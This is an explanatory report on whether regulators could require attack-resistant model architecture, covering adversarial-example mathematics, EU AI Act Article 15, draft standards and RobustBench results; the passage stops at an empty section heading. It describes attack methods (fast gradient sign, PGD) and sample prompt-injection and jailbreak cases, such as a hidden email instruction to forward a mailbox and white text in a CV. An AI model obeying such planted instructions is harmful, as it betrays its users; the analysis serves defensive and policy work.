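# Regulatory standards for model architecture that resists adversarial attacks: what could be required and whether it is feasible

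## What would a rule requiring attack-resistant architecture ask for?

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning model is an attempt to make the model misbehave. Attackers can alter a photograph too slightly for a person to notice, put stickers on a road sign, or hide an instruction in a web page that a chatbot will process. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a survey for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, cites research from 2004 about inputs that defeated spam filters. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to produce such inputs for neural networks, the type of model behind most AI products today.

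A government could require companies to build models that resist attack. Before anyone could obey or enforce that requirement, the government would have to decide which attacks it covers, how strong an attacker the model must withstand, which part of the product has to provide the resistance, and whether companies must build the model in a particular way or only achieve a particular result.

### How small changes add up

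A neural network is a long calculation on numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image classifiers, enters the network as 150,528 values, three for each pixel. The first layer of artificial neurons multiplies these values by numbers called weights, adds up the products, and passes each sum through a simple non-linear function. The results go to the next layer, and so on until the last layer produces a score for each possible label. The network outputs the label with the highest score. A language model works in much the same way. Software cuts text into short pieces called tokens and turns them into numbers, and the network scores every possible next token.

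*Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025), a paper on regulating AI, describes a neural network's architecture as the order of its neurons, their connections and the choice of non-linear function. Engineers fix the architecture before training. During training, an algorithm compares the network's outputs with the right answers on many examples and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Nobody writes down the rule by which the finished network tells a stop sign from a speed-limit sign. Ordinary training optimizes only for correct answers on ordinary examples, so it doesn't teach the network to be stable when someone chooses the input with bad intent.

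Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used the simplest possible model to show what can go wrong. The model has one layer and no non-linear function, so its score is a weighted sum of the n input values:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose an attacker may move each value by at most a small amount ε. The attacker raises every value that has a positive weight and lowers every value that has a negative one. Each of these moves pushes the score up by ε times the size of the weight. If m is the average size of a weight, the score rises in total by

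ε × m × n

A photograph with 150,528 pixel values shows the effect. Each value runs from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, and the attacker may move each by two steps, or 2/255, which a person would hardly see. If the average weight has a size of 0.01, changing a single value typically moves the score by only about 0.00008, but changing all of them together can move it by (2/255) × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 11.8. If the model turns scores into probabilities with the usual logistic function, a shift of that size can raise its confidence in a label from 0.3 percent to 99.7 percent.

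The damage comes from the direction of the changes. If a bad camera moved every value by the same 2/255 but up or down at random, most of the effects would cancel, and with weights all of size 0.01 the score would typically shift by only about 0.03. A model can therefore handle grainy pictures well and still fail under attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks to recognize handwritten digits using images with random noise added. The networks still got between 86 and 90 percent of adversarial examples wrong, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly to make a model give a wrong output. A network trained without the noise got 89.4 percent wrong.

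Because a deep network has no single list of weights that gives the worst direction, an attacker who has the network calculates whether raising each input value slightly would increase the error, then moves every value by ε in the direction that increases it. This is the fast gradient sign method. On a simple model that separates handwritten 3s from 7s, it raised the error rate from 1.6 to 99 percent. The digit experiments let each value change by a quarter of the full range, much more than 2/255, though people can still read the digits easily. The method also changed the label that GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time, gave to a photograph, using a change about the size of the smallest step in an ordinary digital image.

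Goodfellow and colleagues also argued that near-linear behaviour is the main cause of the weakness in deep networks, but later evidence casts doubt on this. Their argument assumes that a picture and its adversarial version lie in one region where the network behaves linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption and found that the two lie in different regions, with more non-linearity along the attack direction than along a random one. Vassilev and colleagues mention another explanation, that networks rely on patterns that predict the label well but do not match what people perceive. The sum above shows how tiny changes can add up in a simple model, but the full reason why deep networks fail is still unsettled, and knowing it would help a legislator who wants to prescribe a safer architecture.

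### Attacks on inputs, on training and on secrets

An attack through the input is called an adversarial example when the target is a classifier, and is usually a jailbreak or a prompt injection when the target is a language model. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and words a request so that the model produces something its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone places instructions in text that the model will process, in order to override what its user or operator asked. When that text is a web page or an email from a stranger, the user is the victim. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of these weaknesses to the fact that language models receive instructions and data through the same channel. Database software has long had a similar flaw, which let attackers type a command into a field meant for data such as a surname.

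In poisoning, which happens earlier, an attacker who controls some of the training data can teach the model to misbehave whenever a certain phrase or pattern appears. An attacker can gain that control by buying expired web addresses that a public dataset still lists and putting new content there. An attacker can also publish a ready-made model that already contains the fault. A third kind of attack is used to steal the training data or the model's weights.

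Defenses against poisoning and theft mostly involve how a company handles data and access. For example, developers can check downloaded data against published cryptographic fingerprints or limit how many queries a customer may send. An architectural rule would help most against attacks through inputs, so the discussion from here on focuses on those. Theft still matters for these attacks, because someone who steals the weights can use them to calculate much better adversarial examples.

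A model can also fail without being attacked. For example, a hospital's diagnostic model may do worse on images from a new X-ray machine. Engineers call stability under such accidental changes natural robustness, and stability under attack adversarial robustness. Lawyers may use the terms differently, because the EU Artificial Intelligence Act places accidental causes under "robustness" and deliberate ones under "cybersecurity" (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025, *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*).

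### Threat models and budgets

No model resists every attack, so a claim of resistance means little without a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, can change and wants. A white-box attacker knows the architecture, the weights and any defences, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. Keeping the model's details secret gives limited protection. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods fool classifiers, typically with fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also build a substitute model, attack that, and try the same inputs on the real one. Vassilev and colleagues also describe a history of published defences that held against weak attackers and then failed against stronger ones. Researchers therefore now expect defences to be tested with adaptive attacks, which the tester designs with knowledge of the particular defence.

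The other half of the claim is the perturbation budget, the largest change to an input that the claim covers. The 2/255 in the photograph example is a budget in the maximum norm, which limits how much any single value can change but allows all of them to change at once. Other budgets limit the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, or the number of values changed. A sticker that covers one percent of the picture and turns black pixels white alters only about 1,500 values, but it changes each by more than 120 times the 2/255 limit. A manufacturer's proof that a model is safe within 2/255 would therefore not cover such a sticker.

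Real attackers often ignore these budgets. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing web pages had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its verification steps, including some that used masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people.

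A budget makes two kinds of claim possible. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still gets right under a specified attack, so a better attack can lower it. Certified robustness is a mathematical proof that no change within the budget alters the output on a given input. Both suit images and sensor readings, where the size of a change can be measured. They are harder to apply to text, because a small edit such as adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a complete rewording can preserve it. One attack on chatbots kept the meaning of a request the same but drew a forbidden word as a picture made of keyboard characters, and got an answer that the plain word would not have got.

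A robustness requirement also has to specify which aspect of the model's performance must hold steady. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) separates "robustness of what" from "robustness to what". In a video filter for children, letting a harmful clip through is worse than blocking a harmless one. A shop that looks for shoplifters may prefer the opposite balance. An average accuracy figure would not distinguish between the two kinds of error. On this view, the duty that a model "shall be robust" is incomplete until it names the output that must hold steady, the changes it must withstand and the tolerable loss of performance.

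### Where the resistance comes from

Even if the law names the attacks that a product must resist, a company could comply by changing very different parts of the product, and "built-in robustness" could describe any of those changes.

Under the narrowest reading, the rule would cover only the structure that engineers fix before training. Goodfellow and colleagues studied an early example, radial basis function networks. Units in these networks respond strongly only to inputs close to a stored pattern, so small changes to the input don't add up as they do in a weighted sum. They found that switching to such models could considerably reduce vulnerability. They also saw a tension between resistance to attack and ease of training, which is what makes near-linear models popular.

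Training can also make a model more resistant. In adversarial training, developers generate attacked inputs while the model is learning and teach it the correct labels for them. In digit-recognition experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, this cut the error rate on adversarial examples from 89.4 to 17.9 percent, although the model was still highly confident in the mistakes it made. The researchers had also widened the network from 240 units per layer to 1,600, which shows how hard it is to separate changes in training from changes in architecture.

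A company can add a filter without changing the model itself. For a chatbot, this is often a second model that classifies the user's requests or the chatbot's answers and ends the conversation if it detects something harmful. Filters can be fooled too, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that they may fail on the same inputs as the model they protect.

System design starts from the assumption that the model will sometimes fail. For example, an assistant that summarises email might read a stranger's message containing a hidden instruction to forward the whole mailbox, and obey it. If the surrounding software lets the model read mail but sends nothing until the user clicks to approve, the attack fails as long as the user declines.

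A buyer of the email assistant would probably call all of this built in, since it comes in one product. A researcher who studies models would count the first two and might call the rest scaffolding. Lawmakers have to choose where to draw the boundary. Nolte and colleagues note that the EU Act's robustness duties apply to AI systems, while the research is mostly about models, and that there is no clear legal line between the two.

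The choice also determines who has to comply. Often one firm trains a large model and many others build applications on it. The developer controls the model's architecture and training but may have no control over the permissions a customer's application grants. The customer can restrict permissions and add filters but often cannot change the weights. A strictly architectural rule would apply to the developer, and the approval click that stopped the attack on the mailbox would not count toward compliance.

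### Design, performance and process standards

A legislator writing a rule on "attack-resistant architecture" could specify either the means (architecture) or the result (resistance). Scholars of regulation have used this distinction for decades, mostly in fields such as transport safety and pollution.

A design standard prescribes how someone must build a product. Coglianese, a law professor, cites a duty to install a hazard sign in a certain colour scheme. A design standard for robustness might read: "An image classifier that recognises road signs shall consist only of layers whose output never changes by more than their input does."

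A performance standard prescribes a measurable result and leaves the means open. A robustness standard could read as follows, with 80 percent used only for illustration: "The classifier shall label at least 80 percent of a specified set of test images correctly when an attacker who knows its weights may move each pixel value by up to 2/255." Coglianese and Nash (2003), in *Performance-Based Regulation*, show that such rules can be loose or tight. A loose rule might require a railway to keep plants beside the track from becoming a fire hazard, while a tight one might require it to keep them at least three feet away. The EU Act's demand for an "appropriate level" of robustness is loose. Coglianese and Nash also observe that a performance standard for one small component, such as a pump in a factory, can leave a firm almost no freedom. A numerical limit on how much each layer of a network may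 amplify a change would similarly be close to a design standard in effect, even though it is written as a performance standard.

A process standard prescribes steps to carry out and document. Coglianese and Lazer, in *Management-Based Regulation*, describe it as a duty to plan towards a public goal, with flexibility in how the firm reaches it. The Regulatory Review's *A System for Effective Rule Design* gives the example of a food processor that must assess the safety risks in its operations and draw up plans to reduce them. A process standard for robustness could read, "Before sale, the provider shall identify foreseeable attacks on the classifier's inputs, test the classifier against attacks designed for its defences, and record the results and the remedies." A provider could comply fully and still sell a classifier that a determined attacker can fool. Coglianese and Crum nevertheless favour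 process rules for AI in general, because AI products differ so much from one another and change so fast. They make an exception for narrow uses, and would expect AI-assisted brakes to pass the same test as any other brakes.

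## What do laws and standards already require?

Article 15 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in 2024, imposes a direct legal duty to resist adversarial attacks. Both the article and the public part of the draft European standard meant to give it detail let the company that builds the system choose how to do this, and neither prescribes a model architecture.

Article 15 covers only high-risk AI systems. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses that make a system high-risk, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. An AI safety component can also count as high-risk if it is in a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as a lift, a toy or a medical device.

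### Attacks and accidents under Article 15

Article 15(1) requires companies to design high-risk systems so that they reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently in those respects throughout their life. Article 15(4) covers errors and faults that arise in the system or its surroundings, and Article 15(5) covers attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its weaknesses.

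If software that ranks job applications with a language model misreads a CV because the scan is crooked, the failure falls under Article 15(4). Article 15(5) applies when an applicant adds white text on a white background telling the model to rank her first. The phrase "unauthorised third parties" describes her well, but it fits jailbreaks less well because the attacker is often a paying customer who is allowed to type into the model.

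Read as a whole, the Act doesn't require a system to withstand every attack, although its wording on attacks looks absolute on its own. Nolte and colleagues point out that a system must be "as resilient as possible" to accidental faults but simply "resilient" to attacks. However, Article 15(1) requires only an appropriate level of cybersecurity, and Article 15(5) requires technical solutions that suit the circumstances and the risks. Article 9, on risk management, lets the provider (the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name) leave some residual risk if that risk is acceptable. Nolte and colleagues also read the Act as allowing residual risk.

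A regulator could use the words "as possible" to argue that the existing text already imposes a duty on architecture. On this reading, a provider who knew of a more resilient architecture and didn't use it had not made the system as resilient as possible. The argument is weaker when an attack causes the failure, because the phrase appears in the paragraph about accidents.

Article 15(5) covers poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. Providers must take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control these threats. The paragraph does not specify a perturbation budget, a minimum robust accuracy, or which networks or training methods are acceptable.

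The only design technique that Article 15 suggests for robustness is redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans (Article 15(4)). A second camera helps when the first one breaks, but a second neural network trained on similar data helps less against an attacker, because an input that fools one network often fools another.

The duty falls on the system, but Nolte and colleagues note that the measures may target the model inside it. The vendor of the ranking software could retrain the language model to ignore instructions in CVs, strip out invisible text before the model processes it, or have a recruiter check every ranking. Article 15 doesn't rank these options, so a vendor could use a weak model with strong checks around it.

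Article 15 sets a loose performance standard, Article 9 requires a risk management process, and Article 13 requires disclosure. Providers must state in the instructions for use the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity at which they tested the system, along with known circumstances that could lower it. Buyers can therefore learn what the provider tested, but the Act sets no numerical minimum for the test results.

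The best-known adversarial attack in research, a sticker on a road sign, mostly falls outside Article 15 of the EU AI Act. The article doesn't apply directly to products covered by the laws listed in Section B of Annex I, which include EU vehicle law. Instead, lawmakers must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when they write new vehicle rules. The robustness duties of self-driving car manufacturers will therefore come from vehicle law.

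### Duties on general-purpose models

A hiring system often contains a language model from another company. The Act has separate rules for developers of such general-purpose models, and the strictest of these rules cover models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Developers of those models must evaluate them, including through adversarial testing (Article 55(1)(a)), and ensure adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure (Article 55(1)(d)).

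Cybersecurity protection in this sense covers more than how a model behaves under attack. A recital, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, mentions leaks, theft, unauthorised access and the circumvention of safety measures, which would include jailbreaks. A developer could secure its weights very well and still have a model that anyone can get to help with a crime. The required adversarial testing should reveal this weakness, and the developer must then assess and mitigate the systemic risks it finds. Article 55 gives a vendor of hiring software little to rely on if the model has a weakness that poses no systemic risk, such as obeying hidden text in a CV.

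Developers can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show how they comply. The code is voluntary, as the European Commission explains in its questions and answers on AI standards, and it doesn't carry the legal presumption that comes with a harmonised standard. Its chapter on safety and security asks signatories to make their safeguards robust enough to withstand pressure such as jailbreaking. Commitment 8, which the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets in detail, requires a developer to assign responsibility within the company for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The developer must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. Commitment 8 covers only process, so a company could meet it with any architecture.

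Someone who substantially modifies another company's high-risk system can become its provider and take on the duties under Article 15. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the 2026 amendments to the Act then require the original provider to hand over the technical documentation needed for the conformity assessment, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access for testing. Without such access, the new provider could run only black-box attacks, which may miss weaknesses that a white-box attacker would find.

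### How harmonised standards give the words content

The AI Act does not define "an appropriate level" of cybersecurity. EU product law leaves such detail to harmonised standards, which private standards bodies write at the Commission's request. For the AI Act, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European bodies whose members are the national standards organisations. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, began work in 2021 and includes experts from industry, academia and civil society.

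The European Commission requested standards in ten areas, including robustness and cybersecurity. Commission officials attend the committee's meetings but don't draft the text. After CEN and CENELEC publish a standard, the Commission checks it against the Act and may then cite it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. Once the standard is cited, authorities presume that a product that follows it meets the legal requirements it covers, and an authority that disagrees has to prove that the product doesn't.

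A provider may ignore the standard and demonstrate compliance in another way, but few would want to, since they would have to persuade an authority that their own reading of "appropriate" is right. A sentence about architecture in a cited standard could therefore affect the market almost as much as a sentence in the law, so the wording of the drafts is important.

By December 2026, the Official Journal had cited one standard for the AI Act. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. The law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) identifies it as EN 18286, a standard for quality management systems that gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17. That article covers how a provider organises its work, such as its written procedures for design, testing and record-keeping, so following EN 18286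 creates no presumption that a company's model resists attack.

### The draft standard on cybersecurity

The standard for Article 15(5) will be EN 18282, which became a public draft, prEN 18282, in May 2026. The free sample of that draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), contains the table of contents, the introduction, the scope and part of the definitions, so it shows which subjects the draft covers but not what it requires on each. The full text costs from 149.80 euros at the German standards body, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

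The table of contents lists a sequence of steps. The vendor of the hiring software would first describe the circumstances in which recruiters use it and the assets to protect (clause 6). It would then identify weaknesses specific to AI (clause 7), such as a model that takes instructions from the text it should be assessing, and the threats that could exploit them (clause 8), such as applicants with something to gain. Next it would work out which risks matter (clause 9), choose measures (clause 10), test them (clause 11) and document everything (clause 12).

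Clause 10.3 deals with adversarial attacks and evasion. Its headings follow the five verbs of Article 15(5): prevent, detect, respond, resolve, control. In the public definitions, detection means identifying an actual or attempted attack, for instance by monitoring how the system behaves. A control limits the consequences so that the system can keep running within acceptable risk. For the hiring software, detection could mean a program that flags CVs containing invisible text, and a control could be a rule that no applicant is rejected or invited on the model's ranking alone. A rule on architecture would fit most naturally under "prevent", but the general part and the part on prevention together fill about a page at most.

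The definitions also affect which attacks a provider has to consider. The drafters define an adversarial example as an input with a small perturbation that causes significantly different and unwanted behaviour, so a large black-and-white sticker would not obviously qualify. Their definition of evasion is wider, covering any attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs, whatever the size of the change. They also separate direct prompt injection, which the attacker types into the system, from indirect injection, such as the hidden line in the CV. Clause 10.6, roughly one page long, is the only clause devoted to generative models, although they raise some of the hardest security problems.

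Clause 11.5 covers adversarial testing. Its subheadings require testers to consider which attacks are relevant, how to design and run the tests, and what to assume the attacker knows. The last requirement is encouraging because many published defences have held only against weak attackers. Clause 11.9, "Acceptance criteria", is where one would expect to find a numerical pass mark, if the draft contains one. But the clause shares a single page with two other clauses on testing and the start of the clause on documentation, which leaves little room for separate thresholds for medical scanners, hiring software and border cameras. In 2025, before this draft came out, Tamponi and colleagues similarly complained that the planned robustness standards aimed to apply across sectors and lacked detail for particular uses.

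Two of the four principles for interpreting the draft, set out in its introduction, are directly relevant to architecture. According to Principle 3, security techniques for AI are still evolving and are more mature for some types of system than others. Where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", the provider may use another measure and justify the choice in its technical documentation. According to Principle 4, nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks, and the drafters do not guarantee protection against every possible attack.

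Principle 3 would weaken even a clause that named an architecture. If the full text recommended networks with a provable limit on how much each layer can amplify a change, the vendor of a large language model could reply that no such network of the required size exists, describe its filters and permissions, and still follow the standard. The introduction mentions architecture once, as one of the circumstances that affect how well a security measure works. On that view, a provider takes architecture into account when choosing its defences.

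The public text describes a process standard with a testing stage. According to its scope, the standard also includes "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution achieves its goal. Parts of it could work as a performance standard if the criteria in the full text are specific. But if they only require the provider to meet thresholds it sets itself, a company that sets low thresholds will pass easily.

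### Late drafts and later deadlines

CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*, the catalogue entry for the cybersecurity draft, shows that the draft was due to go out for public enquiry, the stage at which national bodies comment and vote, on 27 August 2025 but went out on 7 May 2026, more than eight months late. Germany collected comments until 15 July. In June 2026 the catalogue gave 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date and listed the draft as not harmonised. EN 18286 was the first standard to be cited, in October, so the cybersecurity draft had no legal effect when its summer enquiry ended.

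Commission representatives blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise, according to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) in its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025). CEN and CENELEC responded with emergency measures. On 30 September 2025, their technical board stopped registering new AI projects that had no direct link to the Commission's request, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025) reports. The board also decided that a draft could skip the final formal vote if the enquiry went well.

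Skipping the vote saves time, but comments from the enquiry will then be left for the next version of the standard (CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025)). If the cybersecurity draft takes this route, an expert's comment in June 2026 that the acceptance criteria were too weak would not be addressed until the second edition. The two bodies call the measure exceptional and temporary. On 27 November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the way the standards bodies develop these texts more transparent (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)).

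The standard for robustness, which covers the accidental failures in Article 15(4), is further behind. Robustness and accuracy used to share one draft, prEN 18229-2. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet from July 2026, lists that number for a draft on transparency and lists no part on robustness. On 4 August 2026, the German standards body DIN opened two projects under the title *AI trustworthiness framework*, EN 18229-4 for accuracy and EN 18229-5 for robustness. The start date may reflect the renumbering more than a fresh beginning, since the committee had already worked on the two subjects together. AESIA's *robustness guideline*, an older, non-binding introduction for companies from Spain's AI agency, still refers readers to prEN 18229-2, which is now the wrong document.

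The delays also pushed back the legal deadlines. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for Annex I products. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* explains that without a postponement, companies would have faced these duties before the technical specifications were finished. Parliament and the member states therefore agreed on new dates in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026. Article 15 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated on 21 October 2026, still says the Act takes full effect in 2028.

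EN 18286 was cited roughly a year after its enquiry began in late 2025. At the same pace, the cybersecurity standard would be cited in about May 2027, some seven months before the first deadline. That would be tight for a company that has to retrain a model, and tighter for one that has to replace its architecture. The German project on robustness started only 16 months before the deadline.

The Omnibus also narrowed the reach of Article 15. Mondaq reports that machinery has moved to Section B of Annex I, where cars already were, and that the Commission must write the relevant AI requirements into machinery law instead. For products that remain in Section A, such as lifts and medical devices, the Commission may limit Articles 9 to 15 where product law already gives equal or better protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems and requirements this affects, so a manufacturer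 of surgical robots will not know for certain until then whether Article 15 applies to it in full.

### Other laws and technical standards

Some member states have added their own penalties. An Italian decree that entered into force on 30 September 2026 introduced criminal penalties for failing to adopt required technical safeguards or human oversight in high-risk AI, according to Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe*. Criminal penalties give companies a strong reason to comply, but they don't clarify the underlying duty. A prosecutor would still have to show which safeguard the law required, and Article 15 leaves much of that to standards that do not yet exist.

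The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements, sets binding rules for reporting vulnerabilities. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product, and a fuller report within 72 hours. According to Mondaq, the final report is due within 14 days after a fix becomes available. This timetable suits ordinary software, where a programmer can find the faulty line and correct it. An adversarial example exploits the way a whole network responds to its input, so a manufacturer may be able to block one attack quickly without removing the underlying weakness from the model.

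International standards offer measurement methods that such laws could use. The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks — Part 1* (2021) gives background on existing ways to assess robustness. Part 2 covers formal methods, which use mathematical proof, and Part 3, still a draft, covers statistical methods. According to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks — Part 3*, statistical methods allow a wide exploration of possible inputs and can reinforce any other assessment. Sampling works well for accidental faults but gives weaker evidence about attacks, because an attacker looks for the rare input that a random sample would probably miss.

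ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. European bodies may adopt them, and the European Commission prefers to build on international work where it fits the Act. But the Commission asked for a new European standard on quality management because the existing ISO standard had different goals and definitions.

Under the British government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published in January 2025, developers should design systems that can withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and failures. ETSI, the European standards body for telecommunications, turned this work into a technical specification and then into a European standard, EN 304 223. The provision on withstanding attacks reads like a loose performance standard, with no attack budget or pass mark. Although EN 304 223 is a European standard, it was not the one cited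 in the Official Journal in October 2026, so following it did not then give a company any presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

In the United States, guidance on adversarial attacks comes mainly from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published the survey by Vassilev and colleagues. This non-binding survey gives developers and regulators a common vocabulary of attacks and defences and describes the limits of those defences. In January 2026, NIST was still asking the public how developers should secure AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with software tools.

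State laws are binding, but they concentrate on what developers must plan and publish. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with the most computing power. The largest of these developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and how they protect unreleased weights from theft. They must also report serious safety incidents, and they face civil penalties if they don't follow their own framework. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also requires large developers to have safety plans and report incidents. Under such laws, a developer would have to address a poor defence against jailbreaks if it created a catastrophic risk, but these duties would hardly apply if the weakness only let strangers read a customer's email.

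China has used numerical pass marks for generative AI. In February 2024 its national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published a technical document with basic security requirements for such services. A provider must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should refuse. The document is formally guidance, but companies have used it to prepare the security assessments that Chinese regulators expect before a public launch.

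These figures show that a government can set numerical standards for how a language model behaves. But they measure answers to a prepared list of questions, and a model that refuses 95 percent of them may answer the same questions when a user rewords them. A pass mark for resistance to attack would also need to specify a threat model, including how many rewordings an attacker may try.

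## Does the choice of architecture make an image classifier harder to fool?

Architecture affects how well an image classifier resists attack, but training affects it far more. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard for defended classifiers, a common network called WideResNet-28-10 labels 94.78 percent of test photographs correctly after ordinary training, but 0 percent when an attacker can alter them slightly. The same architecture labels 67.73 percent correctly under attack when developers train it to resist.

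### Training against an attacker

Most of that gain comes from adversarial training, which Madry and colleagues put into its standard form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average error on the training images small. Madry and colleagues looked for weights that keep the error small after an attacker has done the worst that the perturbation budget allows:

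min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with no value in δ larger than ε

Here θ stands for the weights, x for a training image, y for its correct label and δ for the change the attacker adds to the image. L is the loss, a number that grows as the network gives the correct label a lower probability. The developer picks θ to minimize the largest loss the attacker can cause by choosing δ.

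Nobody can solve the attacker's half of the problem exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps and cuts any pixel change that exceeds the budget back to the limit. With a budget of 8/255 and steps of 2/255, a pixel value that rises at every step reaches the limit after four steps and stays there. The developer then adjusts the weights so that the network labels the altered image correctly, and generates new attacks against the updated weights.

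All this repetition takes about ten times as much computation as ordinary training when each attack takes ten steps, according to *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a large comparison of training choices.

### How RobustBench scores a defence

RobustBench measures robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks described in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026). Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that help the attack, without using the network's weights. An image counts toward robust accuracy only if the network labels it correctly before the attacks and after each one.

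In 2020, Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, a suite of attacks with fixed settings, so developers cannot make their own defence look stronger by tuning the attack badly. They used it to retest more than 50 defended models. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that robust accuracy was lower than the developers had claimed in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points.

*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, also restricts which defences may enter. It excludes networks that behave randomly, for example, because randomness often makes an attack harder to calculate without making the network much more robust. It accepts results from attacks tailored to a particular defence. A network called MeanSparse scored 75.28 percent under AutoAttack, which would have put it first on CIFAR-10, but a tailored attack cut the figure to 73.10 percent.

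CIFAR-10 is a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. The best model on its leaderboard classifies 73.71 percent correctly under attack with a budget of 8/255, and 93.68 percent correctly without an attack (its clean accuracy). ImageNet has larger photographs and a thousand classes, and the attack budget is 4/255. The best ImageNet model in RobustBench's downloadable collection has 59.68 percent accuracy under attack and 78.62 percent clean accuracy.

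The newest entries in both lists date from 2024, and the ImageNet list lacks a stronger result from that year. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a very large network on a web-scale collection of images. It beat the previous ImageNet record for accuracy under attack by 11.4 points, which puts the network at about 71 percent. The model table released with their code lists its accuracy on unaltered images as 83.9 percent. Even this network mislabels nearly three in ten photographs when an attacker can change each pixel value by less than 2 percent of its range.

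### Bigger networks and better shapes

To isolate the effect of architecture, researchers have to train different networks in the same way on the same data. Two papers on the leaderboard come close to doing this for networks of different sizes. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi et al., 2021) supplemented CIFAR-10 with one million images from an image generator. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal et al., 2021) used 100 million. The first number in a WideResNet's name is its depth in layers, and the second is its width.

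| Network | Parameters (approx.) | Robust accuracy, 1 million synthetic images | Robust accuracy, 100 million synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 11 million | 56.66% | 58.50% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 37 million | 60.73% | 63.38% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 64.20% | 66.10% |
| WideResNet-106-16 | 416 million | 64.58% | not listed |

A network with about 24 times as many parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights) gains about 7.5 points in both columns. Another 36 layers then add only 0.38 points.

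A network's shape also matters, though less. *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (Huang et al., 2021) found that extra parameters do not always help and that shrinking the last group of layers can make a network more robust. *Robust Principles* (Peng et al., 2023) combined several such findings in a redesigned WideResNet-70-16, which classified 71.07 percent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under attack. Another team's standard WideResNet-70-16, also trained with 50 million synthetic images, reached 70.69 percent, or about 38 fewer of the 10,000 test images.

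### Activation functions and normalisation

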